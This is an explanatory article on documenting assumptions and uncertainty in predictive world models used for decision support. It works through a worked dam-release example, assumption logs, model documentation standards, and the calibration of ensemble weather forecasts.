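# Documenting assumptions and uncertainty in predictive models for decision support, and keeping human authority meaningful

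## What is a predictive world model, and what does someone deciding with it need to know?

A predictive world model predicts how a situation will develop, usually for each of several actions that someone might take. Dam engineers use such models to estimate how high a river will rise if they open the gates, and medical researchers are building them to forecast how a tumour will respond to different treatments. Decision support means using a model's output to inform a decision that a person formally makes. A model's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys a risk score from a software company, for example, is a deployer and may be unable to inspect the model.

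The model takes as input a state, which is a description of the current situation, and a possible action. It predicts the next state, or only the one outcome that matters, such as a river level. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, write this as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible state at the next time step, given the current state s and the action a. To look several steps ahead, a program feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats; researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. Errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's output, and Liu and colleagues warn that long rollouts can become unreliable. They also point out that no model can predict well from a state that omits something the future depends on. For example, a forecast from a patient record that leaves out earlier treatments can be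 poor even if it looks smooth and believable.

The term "world model" comes from artificial intelligence. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the term now often means a learned transition function with a predictor of reward attached, while other researchers apply it to general-purpose simulators. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only learned models that predict the consequences of actions. The definition in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also includes hybrids of learned and hand-written parts, and does not require predictions to depend on an action. These differences matter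 little to someone who has to act on a forecast, because they face much the same questions whether engineers wrote the equations or a computer fitted them to data.

### Simulators, risk scores and learned models

Engineers write some world models by hand, from physical laws and operating rules. One is HEC-ResSim, which the US Army Corps of Engineers develops for reservoirs. The floodmanagement.info page *HEC-ResSim* lists its inputs, including inflow over time, reservoir storage and outlet capacity. The user can specify a release and see the resulting lake level and downstream river stage. HEC-ResSim does not compute rain, snowmelt or surface runoff. These come from outside, so any error in the rainfall data supplied carries into its forecasts. A second Corps program, HEC-RTS, links rainfall data with models of runoff, reservoirs and rivers for short-term decisions about water control, according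 to the floodmanagement.info page *HEC-RTS*. Wang and colleagues say one advantage of physics-based simulators is that they may come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid. The assumptions behind a learned simulator concern the data and how far its patterns generalise.

A statistical risk score is simpler. It takes a description of a person or case and returns the probability of an outcome, and it offers no choice of action. British doctors use QRISK, which predicts a patient's ten-year risk of stroke or heart attack, to help decide whether to offer statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). But Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that such a score does not show what the patient's risk would be with statins, with a healthier way of life, or with no change.

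Switching the treatment entry in the formula from "no" to "yes" does not fix this. Sperrin and colleagues report that fitted models commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to the drugs' causal effect. This is probably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already in danger, so prescriptions in the records are associated with higher risk. Someone who used the formula to choose a treatment would conclude that the drugs cause heart attacks. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "semantic overreach", which means reading a forecast of what usually happens as an estimate of what a treatment does.

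A counterfactual risk model partly supplies the missing answer by giving one expected outcome for each available action. If Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the model estimates E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X], the average outcomes among people who share the recorded characteristics X. Developers who fit the model to records of past decisions commonly assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those decisions were as good as random, an assumption that appears in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). This is a strong assumption, and it fails if a judge or caseworker acted on something that nobody recorded, such as a person's demeanour.

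Learned world models generate sequences of future states. Developers train them on recordings of how situations changed, often together with the actions that people or machines took. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces an interactive scene frame by frame in response to a user's commands. GraphCast, a weather model, predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables one time step after another. Because it does not choose between interventions, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) classes it as a scientific simulator rather than a world model for an agent. In medicine, Liu and colleagues describe MeWM, which proposes candidate treatments, simulates the tumour after each one and scores the results.

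A model can generate a realistic future that is wrong. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes models that merely generate plausible video from its definition of a world model, since a convincing scene that ignores the chosen action does little to help someone choose. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine, where a realistic image of a future scan may be only visual extrapolation unless it changes correctly with treatment and the predicted probabilities match what happens to patients.

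### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. A recommendation is a proposed action. A decision, made by a person with the authority to act, commits someone to an action.

Software often combines prediction, assessment and decision. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a score leads to an assessment, which leads to a decision. For example, software labels patients above some threshold "high risk" and pages a nurse. Someone has to choose that threshold. A low one catches more patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but also sends nurses to more patients who don't have it. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool, reported that it achieved above 0.80 on a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.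 When outside researchers checked the tool, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it, and hospital staff came to distrust the alerts.

A prediction is sometimes nearly enough to decide what to do. Raji and colleagues give the example of carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep off the rain. Few public decisions are so easy. Many American homelessness services rank applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a score representing the probability of returning to homelessness within two years without extra housing support. Ranking by that risk puts the worst-off first, while ranking by how much housing would lower it can put other people first and achieves the most improvement on average when places are short. Which order to use depends on the programme's purpose, so a more accurate score will not determine which to choose.

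A decision therefore also needs a judgement of what each outcome is worth. The usual rule is to weight the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add these up, and compare the totals across actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* proposes a rule of this kind, saying that planning should optimise expected utility over all the possibilities, not only the most likely course of events. The two approaches can lead to different choices when an unlikely outcome is very bad.

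### A dam operator's choice

In an invented case, a storm is due overnight, and a dam operator has to decide this evening whether to hold the water in the lake or release some of it before the rain arrives. The flood wall downstream stands at 5.0 m. The model predicts that the river will peak at 4.6 m if the operator holds the water and at 4.1 m if the operator releases some. A release costs 1 unit, for the water lost, and a flood costs 10. The control room also has a log of the model's errors on 99 earlier nights.

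| Action | Predicted peak | Room below the wall | Cost without a flood | Cost with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4.6 m | 0.4 m | 0 | 10 |
| Release | 4.1 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 11 |

The model supplies only the predicted peaks. Software that compared them with the wall would recommend holding, since neither peak reaches 5.0 m and holding is cheaper. But the river may peak above or below the predicted 4.6 m. If p is the chance that it tops the wall when the operator holds, and q the chance when the operator releases, the average cost of holding is 10p and the average cost of releasing is 1 + 10q. Releasing therefore costs less on average whenever it lowers the chance of a flood by more than 10 percentage points.

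Suppose for simplicity that a release removes the danger. If the chance of flood is 5 per cent, holding has an average loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for releasing, so holding is better. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average loss from holding rises to 2, and releasing is better. The figure of 4.6 m is compatible with either chance. The losses are open to argument too, because somebody judged a flood to be ten times as bad as a release. A farmer who needs the water in August might put that ratio lower than a family living behind the wall.

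Real operators have recently gained this kind of discretion. At Lake Mendocino in California, the old rules required them to release water to make room for the next storm, whatever the forecast. The revised manual lets the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers keep an additional 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) in the lake when forecasts and decision tools indicate that this is safe (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 2025, *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino*). According to the slides for *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), the water manager decides whether to keep or release that water.

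### What "4.6 m" leaves out

Some of the doubt about the forecast comes from chance in the storm itself. Two storms that look alike this evening can drop their rain on different valleys. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the developer may have had few records of heavy rain on already soaked ground, and more records or a better model could reduce the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues divide a world model's predictive distribution in the same way, into randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the model.

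A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions, actions and time spans for which someone has shown it to be reliable. Talbot and Yeates report that American forecasts of heavy rain are most skilful in the West, where mountains and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) shape the storms, and generally less skilful in the centre and the Southeast. The time span also matters at Lake Mendocino, where operators need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to flow past the flood-prone town of Guerneville. A forecast that is reliable only for the next day would be too short for them.

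Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. An operator who sees the river gauge rise faster than predicted, but still relies on the forecast of 4.6 m, may be showing this bias.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, but an operator who cannot check the output can over-rely on it without being biased.

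The operator in the example sees a prediction on a screen but does not know what assumptions it depends on. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the prediction to be reliable, whether or not anyone has written it down. The prediction may depend on all the gates working, the ground being no wetter than usual, or a particular rain forecast being right. The screen also doesn't show how large past errors were. With 0.4 m to spare, the operator needs to know how often the river has peaked more than 0.4 m above the predicted level. The log can be used to count those cases or, with a method such as conformal prediction, to calculate a range around the prediction.

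Either is useful only if tonight resembles the 99 nights in the log. If those nights brought ordinary winter rain and this storm is larger than all of them, the model is extrapolating, but "4.6 m" looks the same on the screen as it would on a routine night. The log also records only what happened after the action operators took each night, so they could measure the model's error for that action and no other. If they nearly always released water before a big storm, the log has almost no evidence about what happens when they hold it back.

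## How should developers write down what a model assumes?

Developers can record each assumption as a short entry that someone else can check. For the dam's gates, for example, they would write that the forecast after a release depends on every gate opening fully, and name the engineer who tests the gates.

### Where assumptions enter a model

Some assumptions come from the question a model is meant to answer, before anyone collects data. The dam's owner asked how high the river would rise at the flood wall, so the developer modelled the lake and the river down to that point. The model leaves out a stream that joins the river below the wall, and that stream could flood the houses beside it even when the forecast for the wall is right. In *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function tells analysts to agree such boundaries with whoever commissioned the work and to set them out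 in a document that the commissioner signs.

Using data adds further assumptions, chiefly that the records measure what they are supposed to and that future cases will resemble them. If the upper valley has no rain gauge, the developer may use readings from a gauge in the next valley. The Government Analysis Function calls these surrogate data, and advises analysts to explore how much uncertainty the data add and to record the decision to use them. Data can also go out of date, so it suggests giving some datasets a "sunset date", after which someone should refresh or review them.

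A model's structure also contains assumptions. A hand-written river model may assume that the channel still has the shape surveyors measured ten years ago, although a flood has since moved the gravel. In a learned model, the equivalent assumption doesn't appear in any line of code, because the model learned the channel's shape indirectly from old river levels.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a model or to the decisions made with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. In the dam example, the operator of another dam upstream may see the same storm forecast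 and release water early, sending more water down the river than the model predicts.

Finally, developers make assumptions about how people will use the output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for American banks, warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. For example, a doctor misapplies a risk score by changing its treatment entry to compare treatments.

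### What an entry should contain

The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping an assumptions log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Adding an observable sign that the assumption has failed and a review date makes an entry useful while the model is in operation. The AQuA Book does not include these two items in its definition of the log, though it does tell analysts to document whether an analysis has a limited lifespan or depends on particular conditions.

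Here are three entries for the dam model. The effects are what the developer found by running the model again with each assumption changed.

| | Wet ground | Gates | Upstream dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | The ground is no wetter than usual when the storm begins | Every gate opens fully during a release | The upstream dam releases no extra water tonight |
| **Evidence** | This afternoon's soil gauge readings | Engineers opened every gate in last month's test | No early release there in five winters, none of which had a storm this large |
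| **Effect if false** | Hold: 4.6 m becomes 4.9 m. Release: 4.1 m becomes 4.4 m | With one gate stuck, release: 4.1 m becomes 4.3 m. Hold: no change | Hold: 4.6 m becomes 5.1 m. Release: 4.1 m becomes 4.6 m |
| **Sign of failure** | A soil gauge reads above its normal range | Measured outflow is too low for the gate setting | The river between the dams rises before the rain arrives |
| **Owner** | Developer's hydrologist | Dam's maintenance engineer | Dam's duty manager |
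| **Review** | Every autumn, and after any large forecast error | After each monthly gate test | By telephone before every large storm |

Of the three assumptions, only the one about the upstream dam can change tonight's decision by itself. If the upstream operator releases water, a decision to hold tonight would put the river 0.1 m over the 5.0 m wall, while a decision to release would keep it 0.4 m below. This assumption also has the weakest evidence, because a large storm might lead the upstream operator to act differently. The duty manager should therefore telephone the upstream dam before anyone spends time on the soil gauges.

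An entry has to give the effect on each action's forecast separately. A stuck gate makes releasing water less effective but doesn't change the forecast for holding it, so a single figure for "gate failure" would mislead someone comparing the two actions.

A sizeable model has hundreds of assumptions, and nobody could maintain an entry like this for all of them. Under the Government Analysis Function's principle of proportionality, the effort spent on checking depends on the complexity of the analysis and the harm an error could do. Some of the Function's rules are mandatory in every case. For example, every analysis must have user documentation, even if the analyst is the only user, and the person who formally checks it must not be the person who carried it out. The contents of the log are only recommended, but an analyst who leaves something out is expected to explain why.

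### What the main formats require

Model cards are the most common format for machine-learning models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as one- or two-page documents to accompany trained models. A card covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and its measured performance, including how performance varies between groups of people or with conditions such as lighting. This helps readers find the model's domain of validity. But the only general place for assumptions is a free-text section on caveats at the end, and the format has no field for how a false assumption would affect the output or who should check each assumption.

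Ecologists developed a more thorough format for simulations, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which Grimm, Berger and colleagues introduced in the 2006 paper *A standard protocol for describing individual-based and agent-based models*. Developers state the model's purpose, what it represents and at what scale, the order in which it calculates things, its starting conditions, its input data and how each part works. They also answer a list of design questions, such as which events are random and how simulated individuals adapt to change. The description is meant to let a stranger rebuild the model. ODD doesn't require evidence that the model works, so a reader of an ODD description of the dam model would learn that it treats the upstream dam's outflow as fixed, but might not learn whether that was reasonable.

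TRACE adds this evidence under eight headings, which Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues (2014) set out in *Towards better modelling and decision support*. The headings include an evaluation of the data, a justification of the simplifying assumptions, checks on the computer code, an analysis of how changes in the inputs affect the output, and a comparison with observations not used to build the model. Of the formats for scientific models, TRACE comes closest to covering the evidence and effect rows in the table above. But it mainly documents how developers built and tested a model, and it doesn't give an assumption that may fail years later a standing owner or a review date.

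The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for research papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers have to report whom they studied, how they defined the outcome, how they dealt with missing data and what treatments patients received. The blood-pressure problem in risk scores arises from those treatments. The checklist also covers how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. Like ODD, it is a standard for reporting, so a paper about a poor model can satisfy every item.

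The AQuA Book goes further than these formats on responsibility, because it links each assumption to the person who made it and the person who approved it. For black-box models, whose workings are hard to inspect, the Government Analysis Function also wants analysts to consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and a threshold or timetable for retraining. However, a log can only list the assumptions that somebody noticed. The developer of the dam model might have treated the upstream outflow as a constant without thinking of it as an assumption.

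American bank regulators used to be more specific about documentation than they are now. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said documentation should be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. It also said banks should review each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this text. The new guidance has a short paragraph saying that documentation helps with continuity and with fixing problems, but it sets no minimum contents. Elsewhere, it does describe documenting assumptions and qualitative judgements as part of checking a model's design.

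The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Its advice to look at an organisation's models together, because several may rely on the same assumption, applies well beyond banking. For example, if a river authority used one rain forecast in its models for six dams, an error in that forecast could make all six models wrong at once.

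### What European law requires

Under Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation before putting them on the market and keep it up to date. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include some used in hiring, credit and the supply of water and electricity. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the main design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", the data, the testing, the system's limitations, foreseeable sources of risk and a plan for monitoring the system in use.

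This file is for regulators and the bodies that assess compliance. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, foreseeable misuse, and the input data it needs. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, the system's expected lifetime, and required maintenance.

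A deployer may therefore learn that heavy rain affects accuracy without seeing the assumption in the technical file that explains why. Neither provision expressly requires the provider to calculate how much the output would change if a particular assumption failed. A deployer who needs that figure would have to ask for it in the contract, as would the dam's owner if it wanted entries like the ones above.

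### The case for explicit assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be able to prove that an AI system is safe, or at least to put a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm. Any such proof depends on a world model, so they rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the way developers built the system |
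| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are hidden |
| 2 | A learned model that generates possible causal explanations, which people can test against models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the safety requirement has to hold in every possible world |

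A neural network trained on past river levels would be at Level 1. A causal model of the river would reach Level 3 if hydrologists had audited all of it. Developers can mix levels by using a rigorous model of the gates and a looser one of how people behave.

The argument for moving up the scale is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that can be wrong, and an explicit world model at least shows what those beliefs are. Dalrymple and colleagues add that designers' assumptions may hold only some of the time, so the model should represent where it applies and how uncertain each part is. They also say people should be able to audit the model or monitor it while it runs.

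They use a simple calculation to show how doubt about a model affects a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a plan is safe within the model for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the dam model had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in each hour, even a flawless proof covering 24 hours would guarantee safety with a probability of only 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent.

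Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world's complexity doesn't rule out an accurate model, because the model can include its own uncertainty. They add that if nobody can model a system well enough to show that it meets a safety requirement, presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up some accuracy to remain understandable, and they suggest specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. The dam's developer could do this for the upstream operator by calculating the peaks with and without an early release. A plan to release water tonight would pass because the river stays below the wall in both cases.

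This is a proposal for systems that mostly do not exist yet, and its upper levels may be out of reach for anything involving people or ecosystems. Making assumptions explicit is useful even without reaching those levels. An engineer can check a written claim about the upstream dam by phone, but has no specific claim to check if the assumption exists only as a pattern in a neural network.

### Precise numbers and hidden assumptions

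Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's output changes when its inputs change. *What do I make of your latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2013) argues that this is too narrow for models that inform public decisions, and proposes sensitivity auditing, which also examines how and why people built the model. The title refers to a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him. The paper argues that mathematics can work in the same way, because a precise figure can discourage people from asking about the choices behind it.

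One checklist for auditing models has seven rules. An auditor looks for assumptions the developers left unstated, and checks whether the model addresses the right problem and whether anyone understated the uncertainty of the inputs to get a usable answer. Another rule is to vary uncertain inputs together, because changing one at a time can miss dangerous combinations.

In the dam model, wet ground alone raises the predicted peak from 4.6 m to 4.9 m if the operator holds the water. Suppose 10% more rain than forecast, on ordinary ground, raises it to 4.8 m. Someone who tested these separately would conclude that the wall was high enough in both cases. But if both happen and their effects add up, the river reaches 5.1 m and floods the town. The actual peak would probably be higher, because wet ground absorbs less of the extra rain.

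An audit would also examine the judgement that a flood is ten times as bad as a release. If a release would remove a 15 per cent chance of flood, releasing is better at that ratio, but holding would be better if a flood were only five times as bad. A screen that displayed only "recommended action: release" would hide this judgement and make the recommendation look like a technical result.

An exact forecast is easier to check afterwards than a vague one such as "the river may be high", which could hardly ever turn out wrong. Precision becomes a problem when people take the number of decimal places as a measure of how much the developer knows.

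### What audits of published cards find

Most published models now have some documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found a model card for 99.6 per cent of them, safety-specific fields for 75.2 per cent and an acceptable-use policy for 21.2 per cent. They searched for safety-related keywords, which can show that a card mentions a subject but not how well it covers it. Many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests behind them or the conditions in which failures occurred.

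Developers are better at describing how a model works than where it shouldn't be used. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation and about 60 per cent gave out-of-scope uses. Cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, so a deployer comparing two models may struggle to find the matching sections.

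In a much larger audit, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that most cards lacked the sections that matter most here, those on limitations and evaluation. Developers were least likely to fill in these two sections and the one on environmental impact, and most likely to fill in the one on training. This seems to conflict with the high figure for evaluation metrics among the 100 cards. The two audits probably differ because they covered different models and counted different things, since a card can mention a metric without having a proper section on evaluation.

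Even well-regarded model cards omit information that a deployer would need to notice that a model was failing. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten real cards, including five that earlier studies had praised. All ten described the data and the results, but none explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy or which factors affected that accuracy, although the original model card format has a section for such factors. Ten cards is a small sample, but the five praised cards had the same omissions as the other five.

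Published test results are also hard to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

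These audits mostly concern general-purpose AI models, and a flood model built for one dam may be better documented. But evidence from medicine suggests that specialised models can be poorly documented too. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers against the earlier version of TRIPOD. The median paper reported 39 per cent of the required items.

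### Does anyone read it?

A common objection is that developers write documentation to satisfy an auditor and nobody reads it afterwards, and some evidence supports this. Reuel and colleagues say that new forms and checklists for evaluations have not been widely adopted, partly because they make developers enter the same information twice. Mamirov and colleagues observe that people rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how much information about governance its card contained, which suggests that users aren't rewarding developers for better cards.

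The most direct evidence on readers is more encouraging. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made and what it should be used for. Those engineers consulted the datasheet, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. The study was small, though, and participants with the datasheet had it to hand and had time to read it, whereas an operator with a storm arriving overnight has less time and less ready access to documentation.

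As an experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads then tended to rise. The cards probably affected which models people chose, but downloads don't show whether anyone understood a model's limitations or used it more safely. Neither study tested whether writing down assumptions improves a decision made with a forecast, which the dam's owner would want to know before paying for the work.

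Software can check some entries automatically. The sign that the assumption about the upstream dam has failed is a river gauge reading, which software can compare with the expected level every few minutes. If the river began to rise before the rain arrived, the control room screen could replace "4.6 m" with a warning that the forecast assumed no release upstream, and show 5.1 m as the likely peak if the operator still held the water. The developer can build this warning only if somebody has written down the assumption, its effect and the sign that it has failed.

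## How are confidence bounds calculated, and what do they promise?

Confidence bounds are the range within which the true outcome should fall at a stated rate. The dam operator can do more with "4.1 to 5.1 m, 90 per cent of the time" than with "4.6 m". But developers can calculate such a range in several ways, and "90 per cent" means something different under each. To judge any of them, someone has to compare the stated rate with how often outcomes actually fell within the range.

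### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the forecaster said they would. Suppose the dam's office receives a daily forecast of the chance of rain and has recorded 200 of these forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

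These forecasts are calibrated because the first and last columns agree. If it had rained on only 25 of the 50 days in the bottom row, the forecaster would have been overstating the chance of rain on those days. Small differences can be luck, though. A calibrated forecaster who says "30 per cent" on 50 days will often see rain on as few as 12 or as many as 18.

The equivalent check for bounds is coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside them. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) call a model calibrated only if its coverage is right at every level. Its 50 per cent bounds must contain the true outcome half the time, for example, and its 90 per cent bounds nine times in ten.

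Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. It rained on 60 of the 200 days, a base rate of 30 per cent. Someone who forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated without checking the weather, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one.

The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

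Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over the 200 days, the forecaster in the table averages 0.15, while someone who always said "30 per cent" would average 0.21. The forecaster's skill score is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.21, an improvement of about 29 per cent over always forecasting the base rate.

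Squaring the gap also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 10 or 50 per cent gives 0.25. But a good score doesn't prove the forecasts are calibrated, because a forecaster can make up for some miscalibration by separating wet days from dry ones well. Developers should therefore publish both the score and a table like the one above.

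Weather services face the same problem with ranges. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, studied wind speeds at 9,246 weather stations. For comparison, they made forecasts from each station's recent measurements alone, and the resulting ranges had almost perfect coverage. Statistically corrected forecasts from weather models still scored better overall up to 11 days ahead, mainly because they could distinguish a calm day from a windy one. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness, and they aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

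### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same event. The developer runs one model from slightly different starting states, or runs several models, and treats the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Weather services have done this since 1992.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs two ensembles side by side. The older one, IFS, solves equations from physics. The newer one, AIFS ENS, is a learned model that entered regular service in July 2025, and ECMWF replaced it with a second version in May 2026. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe how it produces a forecast:

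1. ECMWF estimates the current state of the atmosphere.
2. It makes 50 slightly altered copies of this estimate and also keeps the original.
3. The model runs forward from each of the 51 starting states, adding random noise as it goes. Even the run from the unaltered state is therefore only one of many possible futures.
4. For any place and quantity, users can sort the 51 results. The 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90 per cent range, and the share of results above a threshold estimates the chance of exceeding it.

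The dam's developer could run the river model once for each of the 51 rain forecasts. If the peak water level was above the wall in 3 of those runs, the estimated chance of a flood would be about 6 per cent.

That estimate is reliable only if the forecasts differ from each other about as much as they differ from the truth. Researchers check this with the spread-skill ratio, which is the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation across its members) divided by the typical error of its average. The ratio should be near 1. If temperatures in an ensemble have a spread of 1 degree but the average is typically wrong by 1.5 degrees, the ratio is 0.67 and the ranges are too narrow.

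A low ratio often means the developer left out a source of uncertainty. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a learned regional weather model with an average ratio of 0.6. Its ensemble varied only the random noise and started every run from the same state, as if today's weather were known exactly. The developers plan to vary the starting state too.

An ensemble's ranges can also be too wide for some quantities and too narrow for others. Lang and Magnusson report that the first version of AIFS ENS had too much spread for various conditions high in the atmosphere. They think this is probably because ECMWF altered its starting states by the same amounts as for the physics-based ensemble, although the learned model makes smaller errors. But when Kocsis and Baran compared the same system with wind measurements near the ground, its ranges were much too narrow, and so were those of IFS. Before correction,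 both ensembles scored worse overall than forecasts based only on recent measurements. One likely reason is that a forecast for a grid square about 30 km wide can't reproduce the gusts and lulls at a single mast.

Bounds that are accurate at individual points can be wrong for an average over an area. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) tests ensembles made by randomly altering the numbers inside a trained weather model. At individual grid points, the spread stayed close to the error. For the average over the whole map, the GraphCast version's spread was 3.2 times the error after ten days, because each member was off by nearly the same amount everywhere. Since a river collects rain from an entire valley, bounds that are right for each rain gauge could be badly wrong for the total.

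### Are AI weather ensembles calibrated?

Two recent studies disagree. In one, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and an operational version of GenCast, were close to calibrated. The physics-based IFS had a spread-skill ratio of only 0.65 to 0.7 for the first days, rising to about 0.88 after five days.

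The difference was largest for record heat. Between 39 and 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2. Selecting days because they turned out to set records makes any ensemble look worse than it is, so comparing the two ensembles is more informative than either figure alone. Another measure in the study avoids this problem by comparing how often records happened with how often they were forecast. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as IFS forecast, and about as often as WeatherNext2 forecast.

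Asch and colleagues tested GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. They found that in most cases the 90 per cent ranges contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time, and that coverage was worse in extreme weather. They also warn that a model can have a good spread-skill ratio without the right coverage.

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different data on past weather. Both relied mainly on reconstructions, in which a computer model fills the gaps between observations. Wessel and colleagues compared the two reconstructions and found 622,799 cases of record heat in one and 795,818 in the other, with only 317,268 in both. With the reconstruction Asch and colleagues had used for temperature, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage over IFS and sometimes did worse. Against thermometer readings from 5,778 stations, the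 AI ensembles were ahead again, but about half of the record temperatures at those stations were still hotter than any ensemble member had forecast. For someone planning for heat in one town, the station figures deserve the most weight.

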